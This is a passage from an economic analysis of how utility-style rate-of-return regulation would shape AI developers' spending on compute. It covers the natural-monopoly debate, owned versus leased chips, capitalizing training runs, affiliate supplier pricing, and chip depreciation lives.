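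Whether a limit on returns would bind for Anthropic depends on which costs the regulator counts. The company's adjusted margin of 15% amounts to about $10 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. If a regulator accepted that measure and allowed a 10% return, the limit would bind unless Anthropic's rate base exceeded about $100 billion. Damodaran notes that the company's accounts show little investment in compute so far, so the limit probably would bind, and Anthropic could raise it by buying compute outright. If the regulator instead counted stock-based pay and the donations as costs, Anthropic would show a loss and the limit would not bind.

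Some analysts expect large profits later. In *Chasing New Frontiers*, a Morningstar assessment, Khan (2026) predicts that Anthropic will earn more than its cost of capital for the next 10 years. Damodaran's valuation is based on an operating margin of 27.5% and $3 of sales per dollar of capital, which together imply a yearly pre-tax operating profit of about 83 cents per dollar invested. If Anthropic could earn close to that without regulation, a 10% limit would hold its profits far below what it could otherwise make. But these are forecasts, and rate-of-return rules adopted today would limit profits that developers have yet to make.

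### Rivals and the natural monopoly dispute

Even a profitable developer cannot charge customers for unnecessary compute if those customers can get the same service elsewhere. Strong competition also tends to push returns down toward *r*, and a firm earning *r* is already below any limit set above *r*.

The incentive therefore depends partly on whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and serving every customer costs another $5 billion. One developer can do both for $15 billion, but two developers who each train a model and split the customers will together spend $25 billion.

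In a 2022 article, *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, the law professor Tejas Narechania argued that AI is a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026) summarize the argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* before replying to it. Like a railroad, an AI model is very expensive to create and cheap to use once it exists, so the leading companies can afford training runs that nobody else will risk matching. They then attract huge numbers of users with low prices and use those users' data to improve their models, which attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib also cite Narechania for the view that government should consider regulating AI companies' rates.

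In 2024, RAND researchers Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk assessed the conditions for a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib point out that this work, like most of the literature, came before both the arrival of models trained to reason through problems and the release of a cheap, capable model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The RAND assessment is now mainly useful as a record of the earlier debate.

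Goldstein and Salib argue mainly that followers can catch up cheaply. Capability rises with training computation according to a power law, so each further improvement takes many times more computation than the last. A company willing to stay one step behind avoids most of the expense, and better algorithms lower its costs further. They say open models, which anyone can download, consistently match the best systems of six months earlier. In the example above, if a follower could train an equivalent model for $500 million, having two suppliers would cost only slightly more than having one, and the leader could charge a monopoly price for only a few months.

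They also doubt that user data still gives large companies a lasting advantage. Developers now improve their models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems in a virtual environment and receives a reward for correct answers. Building good environments depends more on skilled engineers than on having many users.

Anthropic's results show real but limited pressure from competitors. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Damodaran says OpenAI gained market share and some businesses moved to cheaper open models. Khan, however, expects large companies to keep paying extra for the best model and sees early signs that customers find it costly to switch. Damodaran thinks nobody has fully tested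 whether customers will stay.

This evidence supports Goldstein and Salib's view of the present market, but six months can be a long time for a business that needs the most capable model. The incentive to overbuild doesn't require a natural monopoly, since a developer whose customers cannot easily leave can raise its prices somewhat even with rivals. Goldstein and Salib deal only with the market for general-purpose models and set aside the markets for chips and cloud computing.

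Their other objection concerns innovation. A temporary lead lets a developer charge more for a while, and that prospect helps pay for the next model. They argue that price and quality rules taken from utility law would be especially damaging, and that the best response to market power in AI, if it appeared, might be to do nothing for now. Rate-of-return regulation would indeed weaken the reward they describe, because research that made a model much better would earn at most the same return per dollar as a routine purchase of chips.

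### What an exclusive charter would change

Congress could create a monopoly even if the market did not. An exclusive federal charter would give one company the sole right to sell advanced AI in the United States, much as a utility has the sole right to serve its territory. The licenses that the MONITOR Act would require are different, because several licensed developers could still compete.

A charter could create all the conditions for overbuilding at once. With no rivals, the company could probably earn more than its allowed return, so the regulator would have to hold its prices down. The company's investors would face less risk, so *r* would fall. If the regulator had set *s* to attract money to a risky industry and lowered it only slowly afterwards, the gap between *s* and *r* would widen. The regulator would also have no competing developer's costs to compare with the company's.

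How complete the monopoly would be depends on what the charter excluded. People who have already downloaded an open model can keep running it on their own computers, and developers abroad could keep publishing new ones. Unless Congress also restricted open models, the chartered company could charge customers only what its lead over these free alternatives was worth to them. Customers who needed the newest capabilities would pay for the unnecessary compute, and others would switch to open models.

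### How large the effect has been for utilities

Older tests of the Averch–Johnson effect are disputed, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that economists have generally considered the evidence quite weak. Their own study has better data than most. They collected the significant rate cases of American investor-owned electric and gas utilities from 1980 to 2022, including more than 3,500 decisions on the return on equity, and matched many of the cases to the utilities' accounts.

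They began by measuring how much more regulators allowed than shareholders required, and mostly found an excess of one to five percentage points over the past three decades. To find out whether a larger excess leads to more capital, they compared each company with itself from one rate case to the next:

change in log(capital) = α × change in the return gap + time effects + error

The return gap is the allowed return on equity minus the yield on 10-year government bonds. The time effects remove anything that affected all utilities in the same month, such as a change in interest rates. Comparing each company with itself removes its permanent characteristics, such as the state it operates in. The estimate of α was 0.034, so one more percentage point of return on equity was associated with about 3.4% more capital, and the rate base that the regulator approved at the next rate case was 2.6% larger.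 Total operating costs showed no clear increase, which fits the theory. The newer version of the paper, *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026), gives a range of 2% to 4%.

The study acknowledges that causation might run the other way. A regulator that wants more construction, perhaps to create local jobs, may have to grant a higher return to pay for it. Some of the extra capital may also be existing assets, because a utility can enlarge its rate base by taking over assets from another company or its own subsidiary. The study doesn't separate these transfers from new construction.

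By simple multiplication, an AI developer with $100 billion of compute would add another $2 billion to $4 billion of it for each extra percentage point of return on equity. That is far less than the threefold expansion in the worked example, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The worked example compares a regulated monopolist with an unregulated one, while Dunkle Werner and Jarvis compare regulated companies with slightly different allowed returns.

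Their result is also the opposite of the one in the earlier table, where raising the allowed return from 10% to 12% cut the developer's compute from $302 billion to $257 billion. That developer had to earn the higher return from customers who could respond to higher prices by buying less. A utility's customers have few alternatives, and its regulator will usually raise prices enough to pay for approved plant. Investment then depends more on how much the company wants to build and how much the regulator will approve, so a higher allowed return can lead to more investment. An AI developer with an exclusive charter and captive customers might behave like the utilities, while one whose customers could easily do without the service would behave more like the one in the table.

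There are other reasons not to apply the percentage to AI. Utilities generally earn close to what regulators allow, while AI developers are losing money. The clearest increase in the study was in local distribution networks, the wires that carry power to homes and businesses, where a utility normally has no rival. Utilities also had stable credit ratings and expanded their plant gradually. AI developers grow much faster, so they might respond more strongly to the same reward, or growth in demand might hide the response completely.

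Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also estimate that excess returns cost American customers about $7 billion a year ($3 billion to $11 billion, depending on the benchmark). Most of that is the higher return on capital the companies would have owned anyway, and the cost of additional capital is modest. If AI followed the same pattern, customers would lose more from an overgenerous return than from unnecessary data centers.

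### Delay between price reviews

Regulatory lag, the delay between rate cases, weakens the incentive to overbuild because a company can keep what it saves until the next review.

The developer in the earlier example could replace $20 billion of its compute with more engineers, but if prices adjust at once, the change costs it $400 million a year of profit. If the regulator has just set prices and will not review them for three years, the developer can let $20 billion of chips wear out without replacing them, hire the engineers, and keep the whole saving of $2.6 billion a year, or $7.8 billion over the three years. After the review it loses $400 million a year, and those losses would take almost 20 years to cancel the gain, ignoring interest.

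A developer that buys unnecessary compute just after a review must bear the cost itself until the next review. It would gain more by buying shortly before the test period on which the regulator will base new prices. A developer could therefore reduce its compute early in each review cycle and rebuild it toward the end, and a regulator might mistake the rebuilding for ordinary growth.

Companies also have some control over the delay. The average interval between rate cases in Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's data was a little over three years, but utilities can usually choose when to ask for a new case. An interval one year longer was associated with a return gap about 0.14 percentage points wider, which suggests that companies wait when their allowed return is favorable and apply sooner when it is not. Allowed returns also rose faster after interest rates increased than they fell after interest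 rates decreased. So although delay rewards efficiency, it can also preserve the gap between *s* and *r* that gives companies an incentive to own extra capital.

Three-year intervals between price reviews would be hard to maintain for AI. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in one quarter, and prices based on its costs in one year could be badly wrong by the next. A regulator would probably want to review prices more often or update them automatically with a formula. Utility regulators already let companies pass on changes in fuel prices this way, and the average returns in S&P Global's survey cover some decisions made under formula plans. If the formula also added new compute to the rate base each year, prices would stay closer to costs, but the developer would have much less time to profit from owning less compute.

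## Which compute would count as capital

A formula that adds new compute to the rate base every year can add only what the regulator accepts as the developer's capital. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so under ordinary utility accounting they would have almost no rate base at their first rate case. They could build one quickly by buying the compute they now rent.

### Who owns the chips

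*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI processor) that would have the same calculating power.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | Main owners of that compute |
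|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Cloud companies, including Microsoft and Oracle |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Cloud companies, including Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Its parent, SpaceX |

These figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, but the pattern of ownership is clearer. Until SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. SpaceX now also rents capacity to a competitor, Anthropic. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for access to two clusters, and either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

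Five companies with huge data center fleets, known as hyperscalers, own most of the rest. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Even these companies rent some compute. Epoch AI notes that Meta has cloud deals with Google and with CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company.

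If a developer is part of one of these companies, a regulator would first have to decide which of the company's chips to count as the developer's capital. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. That is roughly three times what DeepMind was using, and much of the rest serves Google's cloud customers and other products. If the regulator included all of Google's chips in the rate base, people who pay for DeepMind's models would also be paying for the chips that serve those other uses.

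An independent developer has the opposite problem. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, while its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). By the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

### The same chips, owned and rented

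Suppose a developer needs $10 billion of compute, which loses 20% of its purchase price each year. The developer can buy the compute or rent it from a cloud company. Investors in both companies require an 8% return, and competition keeps the rent equal to the cloud company's costs. The regulator allows a 10% return on the rate base and treats rent as an operating cost. The table leaves out taxes and electricity.

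| $ billion, first year | Developer owns | Developer rents |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 2.0 | 0 |
| Allowed return | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rent | 0 | 2.8 |
| Customers pay | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Developer's cost, including investors' 8% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Developer's profit | 0.2 | 0 |

The compute costs the developer the same whether it rents or owns, but customers pay $200 million more in the first year if the developer owns it, and the developer keeps the difference. That profit shrinks as the chips depreciate and totals $600 million over five years. A developer under these rules would therefore want to replace rented compute with its own.

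Moving chips from a cloud company's books to a developer's does not increase the total number of chips. The developer overbuilds when it buys compute that would have been cheaper to rent. Suppose it needs the compute for only three months a year, to train a model. Even if the cloud company charged twice its own costs for those months, the rent would be $1.4 billion. Owning the compute all year would cost $2.8 billion and customers would pay $3.0 billion for it, but the developer would earn the $200 million difference only if it owned the compute. If the regulator let the developer earn a return on compute that sat idle for nine months a year, the developer would buy it.

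If the allowed return were lower than the developer's cost of capital, as the return allowed to an electric utility might be for Anthropic, the developer would instead prefer to rent whatever compute it could.

### Leases, power plants and half-built campuses

Many compute contracts fall between the two columns. An agreement that either side can cancel in 90 days is close to pure rental. Anthropic's newer program, Anthropic Direct, is much closer to ownership. Outside partners secure the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. If chips are worth little after five years, such a lease is hard to tell from an installment purchase, and a regulator would have good reason to count it as capital.

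That decision could determine whether the regulator's limit has any effect. On Anthropic's adjusted figures, a 10% limit would restrict its profits only while its rate base stayed below about $100 billion. Counting a third of the leases it had signed by June would raise the rate base above that level, and the limit would then have no effect until profits grew. But those leases begin between 2026 and 2028, so its profits may be very different by the time they all count.

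American accounting rules put most leases longer than a year on the tenant's balance sheet, but a regulator could still refuse to allow a return on them. That decision would also matter for OpenAI. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will own and operate. SB Energy also plans to build a $33 billion power plant for the site (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described the deal as completing OpenAI's move from building compute to renting it.

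Rate-of-return regulation would give OpenAI a reason to move back. The electricity it buys would be an operating cost, but a power plant of its own could earn a return for decades, long after the first chips on the site had worn out.

A developer that built its own campus would also want a return during construction. The Ohio site's first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and work will continue through 2032. Some regulators let a utility earn a return on unfinished plant. Others make the utility wait until the plant opens, but let it add its financing costs to the plant's recorded value. Under the second approach, if a developer spent $10 billion at the start of a two-year project and financed it at 8%, about $11.7 billion would enter the rate base when the project opened.

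### Why electric utilities preferred their own servers

American electric utilities have already faced a choice between owned and rented computing. Most state regulators counted software on a utility's own servers as capital, which earned a return, and cloud subscriptions as an operating cost, which did not. Travis Kavulla, then president of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, told Utility Dive (2016) that utilities might therefore have a financial reason to choose the less efficient and less reliable option. Jill Feblowitz, a consultant, estimated that a cloud software company charging a typical $1 per customer per month would have to halve its price to overcome the advantage of owned software. One software seller said utilities had turned down its cloud product because they could not put it in the rate base, and had come back when their own projects failed.

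On November 16, 2016, NARUC adopted a resolution encouraging states to consider treating cloud services and a utility's own software similarly, so that both could earn a return (NARUC, *2016 Annual Meeting Resolutions*, 2016). The resolution was not binding on states.

New York had moved first, in May 2016, when its commission said that utilities could capitalize prepaid cloud contracts, meaning that they could record the payment as an asset and write it off over time. Illinois regulators later drafted a rule that also covered services a utility pays for as it goes. Under such a scheme, according to Utility Dive, the yearly payments build up an asset in the accounts, and the utility writes it off over the expected length of the service.

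The Illinois Attorney General's Office argued that the state did not need the rule, according to i360Gov's *Illinois AG objects to incentives for smart meter cloud computing*. Kermode, an accountant at Washington State's utility commission, raised the more basic objection that capitalizing cloud fees would turn short-term operating costs into long-term assets. He added that the rate base already includes an allowance for working capital, the money a company needs for day-to-day operations, and that this allowance covers any investment in cloud services.

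In 2018 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes national accounting rules, began letting companies capitalize the cost of setting up a cloud service. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose system of accounts most state regulators use, followed in December 2019. *The Power of Accounting* (Brockbank, Ha and colleagues, 2025) found that from 2018, many more utilities asked to put cloud costs in the rate base.

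They then compared 41 utilities that they estimated had received approval with 15 they estimated had never asked. After approval, the 41 invested more in cloud computing, had shorter power outages and paid less in fines for security violations. In a survey of 18 people in the industry, 86% agreed that approval would make a utility more likely to invest. An earlier version of the study by Ha (2024) also found that the approved utilities took in more revenue per kilowatt-hour, which may mean that customers paid for some of the improvement. Utilities that asked for approval may have been planning to modernize anyway, so accounting might not explain the whole difference.

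This is the most direct evidence that a regulated company's choice between owned and rented computing depends on which one earns a return. The accounting change would do little for AI, because it covers the cost of setting up a cloud service and usually leaves the subscription, which would be most of a developer's cloud bill, as an expense. FERC's *Accounting and Reporting Treatment of Certain Renewable Energy Assets* (2023) gave utilities separate accounts for computer hardware, software and communication equipment. Similar accounts for an AI developer would at least let a regulator see how quickly the developer was replacing rented compute with its own.

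### Paying the same return on rented compute

To remove the bias entirely, a regulator would have to let the developer earn as much by renting as by owning. In the two-column example, the regulator would add $200 million to the $2.8 billion rent, so customers would pay $3.0 billion either way. The regulator would have to base the added payment on the amount of compute rather than the rent, because a percentage of the rent would reward the developer for accepting a higher price.

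But the rent already includes a return for the cloud company's investors, who paid for the chips. Unless the developer has prepaid, its own investors have put up no money, and the extra $200 million, about 7% of the rent, compensates them for not buying the chips. Adding 7% to Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 would cost its customers about $1.3 billion a year.

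Treating rented and owned compute equally would also leave engineers at a disadvantage, because developers would earn a profit on all compute but still none on salaries. This could give a developer that rents nearly everything a reason to use too much compute, which it hardly had before.

A cheaper option, which Utility Dive calls a modified clawback, lets the company keep, until the next rate case, what it saves by changing its mix of capital and operating spending. Suppose the regulator sets prices assuming that the developer will own the $10 billion of compute. If the developer rents instead, it collects $3.0 billion, pays $2.8 billion and keeps $200 million, the same amount it would have kept by buying. Customers pay no more than if the developer had bought the compute, but the reward lasts only until the regulator resets prices.

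Since 2013, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has treated a fixed share of a network company's total spending as capital, whatever the company buys. If the same rule applied to an AI developer and the share were 60%, each $1 billion spent on chips, cloud rental or engineers would add $600 million to the developer's rate base, so it would have no reason to prefer chips to engineers. It would still gain by spending more on everything if its allowed return were too high. To discourage such overspending, Ofgem also makes network companies bear part of any overspending and lets them keep part of any savings.

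### Is a training run an expense or an investment?

A developer can rent chips for a few months to train a model and then sell access to that model for a year or more, which is economically much like building a plant. Under American accounting rules, companies must generally expense research and development in the year they spend the money, but a utility regulator can choose differently. For example, Brockbank and colleagues note that a utility can record storm costs as an asset if a commission lets it put them in the rate base, although an unregulated company could not.

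Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on rented compute to train a new model, and the regulator spreads the cost of each model over two years. After the first year, the developer begins every year with a new model recorded at $10 billion and an older one at $5 billion. Its rate base is $15 billion, even though it owns no chips. Customers pay $10 billion a year in depreciation plus a 10% return of $1.5 billion, instead of the $10 billion they would pay if the regulator treated each training run as an expense. If the developer's cost of capital is 8%, $300 million of that return is profit.

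A developer that earned a return on training compute would have a reason to train larger models, or train them more often, than its customers need. Extra training can also produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run, so a developer has to weigh spending on training against spending on inference. If rented inference earned no return, the developer would spend more on training than the savings on inference justified. Capitalizing researchers' salaries as well would remove the bias toward compute over researchers within a training project, but the developer would still prefer training a new model to improving the service on an old one.

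A regulator would have to decide whether the cost of a successful model includes the failed experiments that came before it. If it does, more than half of a developer's compute spending might enter the rate base. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, in one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

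The regulator would also depend heavily on the developer's own records. In a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", and it moves that compute among research, model development, customers and internal use. If only training hours earned a return, a developer would want to classify as many hours as possible as training. Owned chips also create a risk of charging customers twice. If the regulator added the chips' depreciation to the cost of a model, it would have to prevent the developer from also charging customers for that depreciation directly.

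### When the supplier owns part of the developer

The price a developer pays for its chips determines how much they add to the rate base. In the original Averch–Johnson model, the firm still wants to buy its equipment as cheaply as possible, as Oliver (1979) explains in *Behavior of a Vertically Integrated Firm Subject to Dual Regulatory Constraints*. That incentive can change when the buyer and the seller have the same owners.

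AT&T owned Western Electric, which made most of the equipment that its local telephone companies used. If Western Electric raised its prices, the local companies' rate bases grew, subscribers paid more, and AT&T kept the manufacturing profit. In *Smith v. Illinois Bell* (1930), the Supreme Court sent a dispute over telephone rates back to a lower court, partly so that the lower court could examine Western Electric's profits on its sales to the local companies. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, arguing that high equipment prices inflated the investment on which the local companies earned a return. AT&T said Western Electric charged less than other manufacturers. A 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but largely limited it to supplying AT&T's own system, so regulators had few sales to outside buyers to compare with its prices to the local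 companies.

Oliver extended the Averch–Johnson model to a utility that buys all its equipment from an affiliate, under a rule that the affiliate may not charge the utility more than it charges other customers. He concluded that the utility would have a strong incentive to combine with its supplier, and that the rule would not generally remove this incentive. The rule also gave the supplier a reason to raise its prices to other customers. An informal look at Canadian telephone companies gave these findings some support.

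Suppose a chip supplier owns part of an AI developer and charges it $12 billion for chips that an independent buyer could get for $10 billion. If the developer were unregulated, its other shareholders would bear much of the $2 billion loss and would probably object. If it were regulated and had captive customers, those customers would repay the $2 billion through depreciation over five years, plus $600 million in returns at 10%. The other shareholders would lose nothing, and would gain slightly if their cost of capital were 8%.

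Developers and their suppliers already have close financial ties. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested significantly in Anthropic while selling it compute, buying its models and competing with it. Anthropic's draft prospectus showed compute commitments of $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*. According to capefearadvisors, another company used about $35 billion of debt to buy Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt.

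The companies involved in OpenAI's Ohio campus have similar financial ties. SoftBank, whose subsidiary will own the site, is a large investor in OpenAI. Deutscher reports that Nvidia, which will supply the chips, is guaranteeing part of the project and buying a $1.5 billion stake in that subsidiary. A regulator would find it hard to treat the rent as a price agreed between unrelated parties.

None of these suppliers controls a developer as AT&T controlled Western Electric. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that its "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares that generally carries no votes. This limits their power to make Anthropic overpay, but they could still charge high prices if Anthropic had no reason to resist. Google DeepMind is closer to the telephone precedent, because its parent designs many of the chips DeepMind uses and could set the price DeepMind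 pays for them.

Nvidia sells to many companies, so a regulator could compare the prices they pay. Google's and Amazon's own chips have fewer outside buyers, so the regulator might have to examine the supplier's costs instead, as the courts had to do with Western Electric. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so its regulator could also ask what the same work would cost on another supplier's chip.

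## How short chip lives change the reward for building

A chip's book life sets how long it earns a return in the rate base. AI chips stay in the accounts for about five or six years, while some buildings stay for 40. A dollar of chips therefore brings a regulated developer much less surplus than a dollar of building, and a much smaller risk that the regulator will reject the spending would cancel that surplus. Even so, the model of the monopoly developer predicts slightly more waste on short-lived assets such as chips.

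### How long AI chips last

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks, its book life ends when the company has written off its cost, and its economic life ends when it earns less than it costs to run. People who argue about how long AI chips last often mix these up.

Chips rarely wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) traces a widely repeated failure rate of 9% a year for GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI) to Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips and memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days, or about nine times a year for every hundred chips. But Meta was counting interruptions, and most memory errors clear up after a restart. Zeoli prefers the record of Delta, a research cluster that ran 448 A100s, the model before the H100, for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Its operators replaced only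 six chips, a rate of 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, although the H100 rate rests on only about two replacements.

Faults that technicians can repair are much more common. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% in IBM's AI clusters. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on Delta and projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more capacity than their workload requires to cover failures. A regulator therefore could not treat every spare chip as overbuilding.

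Cloud companies have kept old chips running for a long time. Google's cloud business retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Zeoli says none of these chips was retired because it had stopped working. These ages are counted from each model's launch, so chips bought later were in service for less time.

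Book lives are shorter. Google's parent, Alphabet (2026), generally writes off servers and network equipment over six years, and Microsoft (2026) uses two to six. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five because of the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, according to its annual report as reproduced by edgar.tools, a database of company filings. Meta (2025) raised the life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years at the same time, and expected the change to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Hudson Labs, quoting Meta's accounts, puts the gain in net income at $2.59 billion.

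The specialist cloud companies use similar figures. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's lenders agreed to straight-line depreciation to zero over six years. But Zeoli reports that loans secured on AI chips run for only three to five years and end before the customer's contract does.

In 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits by choosing book lives that were too long. Zeoli thinks six years is reasonable but objects to spreading the charges evenly. In Zeoli's example, an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. Zeoli assumes about $12,000 a year after that. Half of the six-year earnings come in the first two years, but straight-line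 depreciation charges the same $6,667 every year. The record of how long chips physically last supports the companies. Whether the chips keep earning enough to justify six years depends on what customers will pay for old ones.

### What old chips are worth

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) defines economic depreciation in the standard way, as the rate at which the rental value of an asset from a given year falls as it ages. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rented out the A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020. Six years later the chip rents for between $1.02 and $1.58, which Zeoli calculates is a fall of 18% a year. Housing and powering it costs about 40 cents an hour, so an A100 that has already paid for itself still earns well over twice its running costs.

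Resale prices have fallen faster, because a buyer pays only for the years a chip has left. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running AI models on discarded hardware, collected second-hand prices up to March 2026. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory fell from $12,000 to $1,900 in just under six years, an average of about 27% a year. The older V100 fell from $10,000 to $60 in just under eight years, or about 48% a year. The A100's history suggests that a six-year book life was not too long for that chip, since it could still be resold for 16% of its launch price when it would have been almost fully written off.

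The H100's rent has been less predictable. It was more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 by October 2025. Then a shortage of newer chips sent customers back to the H100, and one-year contracts rose to $2.35 by March 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that by early September the trading platform Ornn put the H100's rent at $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month. That was still half the rent of a B200, a chip two models newer.

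Accounts of the market in late November conflicted. 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily) reported that H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year, and that some analysts attributed the rise to tight credit. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) also reported that H100 rents rose over the week, although rents for the newest chip in its survey fell. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

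A chip's market value can therefore rise while its value in the rate base falls on schedule. A regulated developer with unnecessary H100s could have rented them out at a good price for much of 2026, though it could not have planned on that in October 2025. The rental income would have made overbuilding cheaper than usual.

### Buildings, power equipment and land

Much of what a data center owner buys lasts far longer than chips. Alphabet depreciates data center and office buildings over seven to 40 years. Amazon uses up to 40 years for buildings and 10 to 13 years for what it calls heavy equipment. Neither Alphabet nor Microsoft depreciates land.

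Microsoft has been more cautious about buildings, estimating their useful lives at five to 15 years in its latest accounts. In July 2026 it extended the life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the change reflected Microsoft's "operating history and expected use of these assets," CFO Dive reported. The change will also affect how Microsoft classifies future leases, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Microsoft has kept its estimate for servers at six years since July 2022, when it raised it from four, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

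Long-lived assets are a large part of AI developers' infrastructure. Data center land, buildings and related assets made up about 40% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure at the end of 2025, and servers and network equipment made up the rest, according to edgar.tools (2026). edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* lists Meta's buildings at a cost of $55.6 billion and its servers and network assets at $98.0 billion, with another $50.5 billion of construction under way.

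### What a dollar of each asset earns

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that *r* is 8%, *s* is 10%, and the developer depreciates everything in equal yearly amounts. A dollar of five-year chips then earns a surplus of 2 cents in its first year, falling to 0.4 cents in its fifth as the chips depreciate. The surplus totals 6 cents over the five years, which is worth about 5 cents today when discounted at the 8% that investors require.

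A formula gives the same answer for an asset of any life. If the regulator allowed exactly *r*, the depreciation and return on a dollar of investment would together be worth exactly a dollar today, because investors would get back their money and the return they required. Let *D* be the present value of the depreciation on its own. The rest, 1 − *D*, is the present value of the returns at rate *r*, so dividing by *r* gives the present value of all the yearly balances on which the developer earns a return. The surplus is *s* − *r* on each of those balances:

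extra return per dollar = (*s* − *r*) × (1 − *D*)/*r*

For a five-year chip, *D* is 20 cents a year for five years, worth 79.9 cents today. The formula gives an extra return of 0.02 × 0.201/0.08, or 5.0 cents. For a 40-year building, *D* is 2.5 cents a year for 40 years, worth 29.8 cents today, and the extra return is 17.5 cents. The building lasts eight times as long as the chip but earns only three and a half times the extra return, because much of that return arrives decades later.

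The developer gets this surplus only if the regulator lets it recover the cost. Baumol and Sidak, in *The Pig in the Python*, describe the traditional used-and-useful test, which asks whether an asset actually serves customers. If an asset fails, the utility can recover neither the capital it invested nor any return on it. Suppose the regulator reviews each purchase once, at the start, and rejects it completely with probability *p*. If a rejected asset is worth nothing to the developer, buying a dollar of five-year chips breaks even when

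(1 − *p*) × 5.0 cents = *p* × 100 cents

which makes *p* about 4.8%. If the developer thinks rejection is more likely than that, it would lose money on average by buying chips just for the extra return. For a 40-year building, the break-even chance is about 14.9%.

| Asset | Book life (years) | Extra return today (cents per dollar) | Chance of rejection that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, if capitalized | 2 | 2.7 | 2.6% |
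| Chips | 5 | 5.0 | 4.8% |
| Chips | 6 | 5.7 | 5.4% |
| Heavy equipment | 10 | 8.2 | 7.6% |
| Building | 25 | 14.3 | 12.5% |
| Building | 40 | 17.5 | 14.9% |
| Land | no limit | 25.0 | 20.0% |

The first row applies the formula to a model whose training cost the regulator spreads over two years. Such a short life may be realistic. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* measures how quickly individual AI models lose value and attributes the decline to rivals' releases. It finds that the price of inference of a given quality falls by about 70% a year. For such a model, even a very small risk of rejection would discourage a developer from training too much.

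The last row shows why utilities and their critics argue about land. An acre stays in the rate base at its full price until the developer sells it, and it earns 2 cents per dollar of that price every year.

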